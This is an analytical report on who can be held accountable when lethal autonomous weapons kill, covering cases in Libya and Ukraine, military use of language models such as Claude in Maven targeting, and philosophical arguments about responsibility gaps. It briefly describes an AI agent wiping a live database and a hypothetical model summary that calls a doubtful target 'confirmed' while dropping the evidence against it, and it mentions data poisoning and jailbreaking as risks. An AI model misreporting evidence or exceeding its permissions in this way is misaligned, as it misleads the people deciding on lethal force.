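# Accountability for lethal autonomous weapons, and whether generative AI makes it harder

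## Autonomous weapons and the ways of holding people to account

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decisions once a person has activated it. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Some have guarded warships for decades. The newer ones are mostly small drones with a camera and a cheap computer, and since 2021 several reports of very uneven quality have described such drones attacking people. When a soldier shoots a civilian, investigators can begin with the person who fired. After an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon, they may find a dozen people who contributed, none of whom chose the victim or knew the attack was happening. Philosophers, lawyers and officials have argued for about two decades over who should be held accountable for such a death.

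Armed forces also use AI in decision-support systems, which gather data and recommend targets or plans, while a person decides whether to attack. They use generative AI (models that produce new text, images or code from patterns in their training data) mainly in this supporting role, for instance to summarise intelligence with language models. A person still makes a decision, however hasty, before a strike that follows such a recommendation, whereas an autonomous weapon may strike without any human decision after its launch.

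### What counts as autonomous

Most writers start from the definition in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the standing U.S. policy on such weapons, which replaced a 2012 directive. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the definition covers any weapon that, after activation, can pick out and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions and found that the older one had "human operator" where the newer one has "operator". The change seems to matter little, since the newer text defines an operator as a person.

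The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same words, as one that selects and applies force to a target without human intervention. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* sets out the committee's further explanation that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. This explanation probably matters more for accountability than the definition does, because much of the law on individual guilt depends on what a person knew.

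The two approaches differ on borderline cases. The American definition expressly includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. The directive excludes mines, but the Red Cross wording, read literally, would cover them, since a mine attacks whatever sets it off and nobody picks the victim. The directive also has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected but may steer themselves there, as many guided missiles do. Government experts agreed on a similar description of LAWS during treaty talks in Geneva in September 2026. The American text may be about to change, as Hindustan Times reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it.

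A second set of terms describes a person's place in the decision loop that leads to an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. An analysis in Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised one. It also warns that people use phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" interchangeably, though some concern technical capacity and others policy.

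These labels describe the arrangement for human control but give little indication of its quality. A supervisor with two seconds to react is on the loop in name only, and a drone can change category mid-flight when jamming cuts its radio link. The American directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might do this by choosing where and when to launch, without approving each attack, so the policy does not require a human in the loop.

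### One engagement, from launch to impact

An engagement begins with activation, when a person decides what kinds of object the weapon may attack, where, and for how long, and launches it. If the weapon has no radio link, this is the last human decision. The directive calls for enough testing and training to give confidence that a weapon will finish its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or get further input from an operator.

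The weapon then flies over the area and searches the ground with a camera, radar or heat sensor. It can navigate without satellite signals by comparing the terrain below with stored images. Ukrainian officials say they found such images in the computer of a Russian attack drone in 2026.

An image-recognition program then classifies what the sensor picks up by comparing it with patterns from its training. It produces a label, usually with a score for how well the object fits. If the score is above a threshold that somebody set in advance, the software treats the object as a target. Lowering the threshold reduces missed targets but increases attacks on the wrong things. Errors also depend on what else is in the area. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 vehicles cross it in a day and 20 of them are armoured carriers. Software that recognises 95 per cent of the carriers and mislabels 1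 per cent of the other vehicles would flag 19 carriers and about 10 civilian vehicles, so roughly a third of its attacks would be on civilians. On a road without civilian traffic, the same software would make no such mistake. The error rate therefore depends on both the developer's work and the commander's choice of place, which makes it hard to blame either of them alone.

In the last step, the attack, the weapon steers towards the object until impact. This step can fail even when the object was labelled correctly, because a drone may clip a wall or lose sight of a moving vehicle. To find out whose mistake caused a death, an investigator has to know which step failed.

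### The record of use

Automatic defence is the oldest and best documented use. Since the 1970s, ships have carried radar-guided guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles using criteria the crew has set. The directive exempts several supervised systems of this kind from the special approval it requires from senior officials, if they defend bases, ships or vehicles and attack only objects, not people. These systems have caused comparatively little alarm because their targets are missiles and aircraft and a crew is standing by.

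The first widely reported attack on people is much less certain. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had hunted retreating fighters in 2020 with drones and with autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, the weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel did not describe any particular attack in which software had picked the victim, or attribute any specific death to such an attack, but many news stories reported this as the first killing by a robot. It is reasonable to conclude that a weapon with the capability was in the fighting, but it is still unclear whether anyone used that capability.

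There is good evidence from Ukraine for one limited form of autonomy, terminal guidance, which soldiers also call last-mile autonomy. A pilot finds and designates a target, and software flies the final stretch. A reporter for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm. The pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, and the drone locked on. The pilot then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard computer takes over for about the last 500 metres. Its neural network was trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use the drone. According to Hindustan Times, Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the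 start of the year, though this is the ministry's own count.

Under the American definition these drones are semi-autonomous, because a person selects the target. There is clear pressure to make them more autonomous, since a drone without a radio link has no signal for the enemy to jam or trace to its operator. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that machines can decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes or longer. He sells the machines, but the advantage against jamming does not depend on his claim. Removing the link, however, also removes a person's means of calling off the attack.

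Two claims that surfaced in 2026, one of them from Ukraine, concern drones that went further. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a 10 June report that drones in a so-called Terminator mode killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, without human oversight. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* gives the number of drones as ten and traces the account to people in Ukraine's defence industry, including a drone maker who spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Small Wars Journal rightly adds "if confirmed", since the account comes from the industry describing its own product two years after the event.

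Physical evidence supports the other claim. On 6 July 2026 about six Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. A 19-year-old student and two men died. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, based on Ukrainian officials, drone specialists and forensic investigators, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons for thinking the drones had no pilot. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. The computer module was not encrypted, so experts could read the stored terrain images and the code, which they said showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

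These findings vary in strength. A missing antenna rules out a remote pilot, but it is equally consistent with a drone that flies to a fixed point a person chose beforehand, as cruise missiles have done for decades. Only the code indicates that software picked the target, and the public has to rely on specialists on one side of the war for what the code contains. Meduza also points out that the wreckage in the newspaper's photographs came from other drones in the attack, not the one that killed people. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting. That description seems fair, provided that "documented" does not mean "proven".

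How much the software decided is also less clear than the headlines suggest. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators aimed the drones at a particular petrol station, and the software then looked for something it had learned to recognise, apparently propane tanks. If the station was the target, a person selected it and the software only found a point to hit, but if the tanks were the target, the software selected them. The reported list of target types in the code supports the view that the weapon was autonomous. Even so, a prosecutor could examine the human decision to choose the station. The Insider also attributes the deaths to a failure to steer around a building. A drone that steered as poorly could have hit the same wall even if a pilot had picked its target.

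More cases are likely. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine's former defence minister has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. The software in these accounts is narrow image recognition. Azhnyuk told NPR that the software on his drones is very different from the AI in the data centres behind Claude, a language model.

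### Three rules for every attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds the people who plan and carry out attacks, whatever weapon they use. Its rule of distinction allows them to aim only at fighters and military objects. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must assume so. In an autonomous weapon, a classifier does much of the work of distinguishing targets from civilians, so somebody has to judge before the launch whether it can do this reliably in that particular place.

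The proportionality rule applies to attacks on lawful targets that will also hurt civilians. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attack is judged on the information available beforehand, not on its outcome. A label such as "troop carrier" does not show how much the vehicle matters to the battle that day or who is standing next to it, and the comparison requires both. The person who activates the weapon must therefore weigh the expected harm against the advantage in advance, for every attack that the weapon might make.

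The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Without a radio link to the weapon, no person can call off the attack. A commander can partly compensate by restricting the weapon to a smaller area or a shorter flight, or by using it when the roads are empty.

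### The bus case

In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to stop enemy armour. An operator marks an area on a map and sends in a loitering munition, a small aircraft with an explosive charge that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it. This one is set to attack armoured vehicles. A civilian bus drives into the area, the software classifies it as a troop carrier, and the munition destroys it.

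Six people or bodies had a part in this, and each had a different chance to prevent it.

| Person or body | Part in the strike | What an investigator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Entered the area and target type, launched the munition | Could the operator see the bus, and was there time to abort? |
| Commander | Chose the weapon, the place and the hour | Did the commander know that buses used the road? |
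| Legal adviser | Advised on whether the attack was lawful | Did anyone tell the adviser how often the software errs? |
| Tester | Measured the weapon's performance before use | Did the trials include buses, dust and poor light? |
| Developer | Chose the training images and the threshold | Did the firm know of the confusion, and did it warn the buyer? |
| Procuring ministry | Set the requirements, bought and approved the weapon | Did officials accept a known weakness? |

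American policy assigns much of this work explicitly. Under the directive, the military departments must test the weapon, certify that operators are trained, and arrange a legal review. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it goes into service. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new round of approval. Commanders in the field must keep to the uses for which the weapon was tested and approved. These rules give an investigator names and documents to start from. They also divide the decision among many officials, each of whom can say, perhaps truthfully, that he or she relied on the previous one.

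### Four routes to accountability

Holding a person or body to account means making them explain what happened and face a consequence for it. An accountability gap exists when, in practice, nobody can be made to explain a harm, be punished for it or pay for it. The families of the bus passengers, or others on their behalf, might try four main routes to avoid such a gap.

In a criminal case, a military court, an ordinary national court or an international court tries an individual, who may go to prison. The prosecution must prove a state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or, in some legal systems, recklessness, so an honest mistake about a target is usually not a war crime. In the bus case, this requirement could defeat a charge against the operator. The case would be stronger against a commander who knew that buses used the road and launched the weapon anyway.

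A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so if an attack broke the law of armed conflict, the state owes reparation even if every soldier acted in good faith and no one is found guilty. That obligation is hard to enforce because another state usually has to bring the claim, and many states have not accepted the jurisdiction of a court that could hear it.

Victims can also bring a civil claim for compensation against a government or the company that made the weapon. They need to show, for example, carelessness or a defective product, which is easier than proving criminal guilt. But governments are often immune from claims over acts of war, manufacturers may share that immunity, and a family in a war zone would struggle to obtain a company's test records.

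The political or institutional route relies on parliaments, inspectors, military inquiries and the press. It can end a career, withdraw a weapon from service or change the rules for its use without proof of a crime. American law, for example, requires the defence secretary to report to Congress every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. This route is the most flexible of the four and the easiest to block, since the institution being examined often controls the files.

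Each way of holding people to account needs evidence of what the weapon did, and the explosion may destroy that evidence. The specialists at Zaporizhzhia were lucky to have drones that had failed to detonate and a computer that its makers had left unencrypted.

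## Where generative AI enters targeting and command

The drones described so far rely on image recognition models trained for one task. Since late 2024, the software that American military staff use to find targets and plan strikes has also included a language model, a generative model trained mainly on text. A mistake in the model's output can mislead the person who orders a strike and cause a death even if no autonomous weapon is used.

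### How a language model differs from an image classifier

The image classifier in such a drone can return only labels from a list its engineers wrote, so a tester can feed it ten thousand pictures of buses and count how many are mislabeled as "troop carrier".

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the model, which developers adjust during training until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of writing. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Multimodal models accept images as well as text.

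This procedure does not by itself check a statement against the world. A model may write "Two sources confirm armour at the crossing" because that is a likely continuation of a file that mentions two sources and a crossing, even if the sources disagree. Engineers call this a hallucination. Hallucinations are hard to spot because they read as smoothly as the true sentences around them and usually carry no confidence score. Developers can make the model cite the documents it used, but someone still has to check the statement against them.

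A user can also ask a language model anything and get an answer in any form, so testers cannot list the possible outputs in advance or sum up their quality in one error rate. A summary can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true. The requests "Is this vehicle a military target?" and "List the reasons why this vehicle is a military target" will produce different texts from the same file, and the second asks for only one side. Because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, even an identical request may produce a different answer.

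In CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Matt Mande and Gregory Allen write that developers often train computer-vision systems on specialised data for specific tasks, while language models learn from a general mix of web text, books and code. A language model can therefore attempt tasks that nobody trained it for, but nobody will have measured how well it does them unless the military runs its own trials.

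People disagree about how far this unreliability can be fixed. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, that a model performs only a limited number of operations per token and so must fail at tasks that require more operations than its tokens allow. The argument is strongest against a model that answers at once. Newer models can raise the limit by writing out long intermediate steps or passing a calculation to other software, but neither method ensures that what they output about a road in a war zone is true. In *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025), the arms researcher Vincent Boulanin raises the more practical objection that engineers lack robust methods for estimating how often a generative model's output is untrustworthy.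 If so, nobody can give commanders the error rate they need to judge the risk.

### What Maven does

The best documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to analyse drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over.

Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Mande and Allen report that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user can select a box, compare nearby aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said staff used to need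 eight or nine separate systems to do this.

Most of these functions do not depend on generative AI. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) points out that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model. The tool that matches weapons to targets, called the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, also appears to be separate from the language models. Language models came in through a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024 with Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

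According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, users can now have a model analyse files they upload, set up assistants with access to military information, and build new functions around a language model without writing code. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the agency that handles the military's satellite imagery, has described a larger role for language models. He said they can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible responses.

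*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system grew from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 in September. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Harper also reports that Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

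These figures come from officials promoting the system, and they measure output. An anonymous official's claim that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, has the same limitation. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, asked at a workshop in June, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" (quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used*, 2026).

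### Whether Claude recommends targets

Reporters disagree about how much of the target selection in Iran came from Claude. The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* makes the strongest claim, citing two people familiar with the system who said that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes commanders using Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and to rank them. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "target identification", among other tasks.

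Defense One gives a narrower account, which it attributes to Shashank Joshi of The Economist. Claude does not directly recommend targets in this account, but helps other modules and models work together, and users can think of it as a sophisticated interface. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) also rejects the idea that Claude was the main driver of target selection, but Defense One took its diagram of Maven from the same firm, so the two sources may not be independent. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that Claude scans and summarises documents while Maven suggests the targets, and that language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions.

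Both accounts could be true. The Post's sources described what the whole system produced, and a user might have asked for a ranked list through Claude while older software did the ranking. The narrower account seems safer to rely on, because Maven could generate targets before Palantir added Claude. But Batir's description of models that find patterns in detections goes well beyond summarising documents. Anthropic cannot settle this, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company does not know exactly how the military used its models.

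Even the narrower role can affect who is killed. If an officer relies on a model's summaries to decide which targets come first, a sentence missing from one of them can move a building up the list.

### Along the kill chain

The kill chain is the military's sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Joshi describes an American version for planned strikes, in which a commander asks for options and intelligence staff compile thousands of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. A specialist then matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, planners write the war plan, and operations staff turn it into orders for units. Generative AI could help with nearly all of this work, but the evidence that it already does is uneven.

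| Task | What a generative model can do | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Summarise reports and other documents | In use, according to several press accounts |
| Identification | Describe what an image shows | Company demonstrations |
| Selection | List and rank targets | Reported use, with the model's part in dispute |
| Weapon matching | Propose aircraft and munitions | In use in Maven, apparently through other software |
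| Legal advice | Draft an assessment of lawfulness | Reported use of AI, with no model named |
| Planning | Draft plans and orders, run wargames | Contracted and scheduled for a military exercise |
| Command of weapons | Turn spoken orders into machine instructions | Research and proposals |
| Damage assessment | Review reports and suggest new targets | Reported use, with the model's part unclear |

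Palantir's demonstrations show how the company envisions using generative AI for identification. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, drawing on reporting by Wired, describes one in which the software alerts an analyst to unusual activity in radar or satellite imagery. The analyst asks which unit it might be, and the chatbot suggests an armoured battalion, based on the equipment. The analyst can send a drone for more pictures, then ask for courses of action. The chatbot offers an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team as options for a commander to approve. This sales demonstration does not show that any unit has fought this way.

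There is little evidence on the use of AI for legal advice. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, writes that the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to evaluate whether targeting is legal. A language model can write a paragraph on proportionality in the style of a military lawyer, but a well-drafted paragraph could hide that nobody had weighed the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, which the rule requires.

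In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded a prototype contract for Thunderforge, a programme to use generative AI in military planning. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), Scale AI leads the work, with software from Anduril and a language model from Microsoft. The military asked for tools that summarise large volumes of information, draft operations plans and orders, and test alternative plans in automated wargames to compare their risks. The first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. In May, Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that the Indo-Pacific staff were about to use the project's work in Pacific Sentry, an annual tabletop exercise against a simulated enemy.

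Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* attributes this time saving to AI agents, but it is an advertisement, and a plan made faster may be worse. The company's further ambitions are still proposals. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on Scale AI's website, Tadross and Jonker (2026) want agents to run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan, and they describe a move from people "in the loop" to people "on the loop".

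An agent is a program in which a language model works out the steps of a task and carries them out by operating other software. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project covering work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Defense One, 2026), and it launched the tools in June. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say that agents will continuously scan intelligence systems and present commanders with options within seconds, but that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is accurate, Agent Network is a decision-support system. Even so, the agents reduce everything they scan to a few options, and the commander may never learn what they left out.

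The agents may be hard to supervise. An intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many defence offices are starting to use agents and that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company and is enthusiastic about agents, mentioned a business whose agent had wiped a live database.

At the end of the targeting chain, software already passes approved targets to weapons. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan describes trials in which a soldier approved a target and sent it on by phone or tablet. In another example, from a Palantir representative, the software sent the target to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to release the missile. Ordinary software can do this, and nothing in the account indicates that a language model was involved.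 If an army combined such a link with summaries written by a model, one person's approval might be the only check between a summary and a missile launch.

### Suppliers and other countries

The Pentagon buys these models from a few companies. Anthropic won a contract worth $200 million in July 2025, according to George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026), and Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. A dispute over Anthropic's terms of use led the Pentagon to blacklist the company in early 2026. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps officer said in March that his service would not use Claude in Maven. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply technology for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any,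 would run inside Maven. A model that replaces Claude may make different mistakes, so Claude's performance in Iran would be a poor guide to how the new model performs.

Israel is the clearest case outside the United States. Boulanin cites press reports that the Israeli military, like the American one, has used OpenAI's GPT-4 to process intelligence. Five people told reporters that Israel also uses Maven, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper adds that Claude partly powers the American version, but this does not show that the Israeli version, or the one NATO acquired in 2025, contains Claude or any other language model.

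### Boulanin's benefits and risks

All these uses leave the attack to a person. In an April 2025 paper for an international commission on military AI, Boulanin also considers generative AI inside the weapon itself. He expects it to help in three areas.

The first area is perception. A model could generate artificial training images where real ones are scarce, such as images of vehicles in poor light, though some researchers have found that training on such data makes models worse. It could also help a weapon interpret a whole scene. Existing software may detect people and an object, while a multimodal model could suggest why the people are running towards it. In principle this could help distinguish fighters from civilians, or from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The second area is human-machine interaction. A model could turn a commander's spoken instructions into computer code,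 and a robot could talk to civilians or to soldiers who want to surrender. The third is adaptiveness, the ability to cope with the unexpected. Engineers have traditionally had to anticipate every situation a machine might meet, whereas a model with general knowledge of the world could simulate several courses of action and change the machine's route or even its mission.

Boulanin sorts the dangers into accidental, adversarial and structural risks. Accidents can come from technical failure, from people using a system in conditions it was not designed for, or from wider side effects of a system that works as intended. His example of a technical failure is a system mistaking a civilian bus for a military vehicle. Each of the benefits also brings its own risk of accidents. Flawed artificial images could train a weapon to mistake civilians for targets, a misread order could send the weapon across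 a border, and poor performance in a local language could make it miss a surrender. An adaptive weapon might also form intermediate goals that its commander did not intend.

Adversarial risks come from an enemy who tampers with the system. One method is data poisoning, which means planting misleading material in a model's training data. Models trained on the open internet are more exposed to this, since anyone can publish there. Another method is jailbreaking, which means wording an input so that the model ignores its restrictions.

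Boulanin uses "structural risks" to mean changes in how armed forces fight, even when no particular system fails. He names weaker human control, faster warfare and harder accountability. On accountability, he cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study, which found that to use an autonomous weapon lawfully, people must be able to foresee its effects, operate it within the rules of war, and trace what it did back to the person responsible. Opaque models make all three harder, because even their developers often cannot explain a particular output.

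He concludes that generative AI mostly aggravates problems that other machine learning already poses. He also expected armed forces to start by using it for support work, such as logistics and intelligence analysis, and to keep it out of critical weapon functions for some time unless war or commercial pressure changed their minds. The record so far broadly fits that forecast. But in Maven, intelligence analysis feeds directly into target lists, so an error in the analysis can kill people just as a weapon error can.

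### The bus case with a language model

In a second version of the bus case, the commander again wants to stop enemy armour, but uses no autonomous weapon. A drone films a large vehicle approaching a bridge, and a classifier labels it a troop carrier with a middling score. An analyst asks a language model to summarise everything on file about the vehicle. The file contains the label and score, a report from two days earlier of troop carriers on the same road, and an intercepted call about collecting some men at six. It also contains a notice, in the local language, that a bus company has moved its evening service to that road.

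The model writes a four-sentence summary that describes a troop carrier taking soldiers to the bridge, "confirmed by imagery and intercepts", and recommends striking it before it crosses. The summary omits the score, the age of the report and the bus notice. The commander reads the summary, glances at a blurred picture and approves the strike. A pilot fires a missile and destroys the bus.

This time an investigator can name the person who chose to attack that vehicle at that moment. The commander's defence would be that the summary described a confirmed military target. Most of the summary had some basis in the file, but the classifier's result was doubtful. The model left out that doubt when it wrote the summary, and no person chose the word "confirmed".

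The investigator would also have new people to question. The analyst asked for a summary and could also have asked for evidence against choosing that target. The company that connected the model to the files may have added standing instructions about length and style, which could explain why the notice was missing from the summary. The model's developer may not know that anyone used it for targeting. The officials who permitted that use may never have tested the model on files with contradictory evidence. With enough time and a translator, the commander could have opened the file and found the bus notice.

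## The moral argument for a responsibility gap and its critics

In the first version of the bus case, the munition picked out the bus without a human decision, and some philosophers think it would then be unfair to blame anyone for the deaths. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone ought to be morally responsible but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Better courts or fuller records might close an accountability gap, but they could not close a responsibility gap, because even an investigator who knew every fact about the strike would find nobody who deserved the blame.

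### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). A person deserves praise or blame for an action if and only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. For example, a driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug from a bottle that a stranger mislabelled lacks knowledge.

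Both excuses have limits. The nurse has no excuse if the mistake was obvious and she never looked at the bottle. A drunk driver has little control at the moment of the crash, but people blame him because he was sober when he started drinking and knew he would drive home. Much of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns how far an earlier decision, such as launching the weapon, can make a person responsible for what happens later.

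### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* in 2004. He starts from how responsibility for a machine is ordinarily divided. The manufacturer passes control to the operator by explaining in the manual what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles don't normally explode.

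Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement. In his first example, a vehicle on Mars photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars, which was not part of the program. Neural networks make the problem worse because engineers can test how a network behaves but cannot inspect what it has learned or failed to learn. Systems that learn by trial and error during use must also make some errors in order to improve.

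He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover some of what they do.

The Mars example shows that nobody could predict this particular accident, but the programmer could surely foresee that the vehicle would sometimes drive into a hole. Matthias replies in a footnote that even if 97 per cent of elevators worked within 1 per cent of their best performance, this would not rule out errors and so would not help settle who is responsible. That does not seem to answer the objection. A driver who speeds past a school cannot know which child will step into the road, but he is responsible if he hits one, because he knew the danger and had no good reason to create it. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without properly advertising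 its dangers.

### Sparrow's case against killer robots

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar idea to war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It acts with full knowledge of the situation and has reasons for what it does, perhaps having calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

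Sparrow's first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks armies owe their enemies at least this much respect, and that denying it means treating them like vermin. Grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The rules of war also have to apply to somebody, or no court could enforce them. Sparrow accepts that accidents sometimes leave a death for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result.

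He then considers who might be responsible. If the programmers warned the buyers that the weapon can attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to those who use it anyway. More importantly, as a machine learns and decides more for itself, its makers become less able to predict or control it. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is the harder case, because armies already hold commanders responsible for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow agrees that the same rule might work for autonomous weapons if autonomy meant only that they were unpredictable. But he means weapons that really choose their own targets. Orders influence such a weapon without determining what it does, so at some point the commander would be taking the blame for a choice he or she did not control.

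Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be blamed either, because only something that people could punish can be responsible, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that would move others to sympathy or remorse. No foreseeable machine has this capacity. If one did, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using machines to spare soldiers' lives.

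An army could declare the commander responsible, but that would be unfair to the commander, and leaving nobody responsible would be unfair to the people killed. Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons is unethical. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) treats this dilemma as the classic statement of the argument.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the adults who sent him do not fully control what he does, but he is too young to be responsible for it. Sparrow expects intelligent weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

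### How well the bus case fits

Neither argument fits the first version of the bus case very well. The munition's developers finished training its classifier before the launch, so they had the chance to test everything it had learned. Matthias's argument would be much stronger if the software had kept learning over many missions and gradually changed what it counted as a troop carrier.

The aircraft in Sparrow's example recognises the soldiers and kills them anyway, whereas the munition mistakes a bus for something else. Sparrow says existing autonomous weapons are still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. On this view, the commander who launched the munition would be responsible for the strike on the bus, much as if a shell had hit it. Sparrow's argument is about future machines with something like beliefs and values, so it does not prove that nobody is responsible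 when a present-day drone hits the wrong vehicle.

A less famous passage in the same article applies more directly to the second version, in which a language model summarised the file. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who makes the final decision but relies on a computer to interpret radar data and mark aircraft as friend or foe. He asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the computer is wrong, and concludes that human approval does not fully remove the problem. The commander who read the word "confirmed" was in a similar position, except that the commander could have opened the file.

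### Four gaps and a desire to punish

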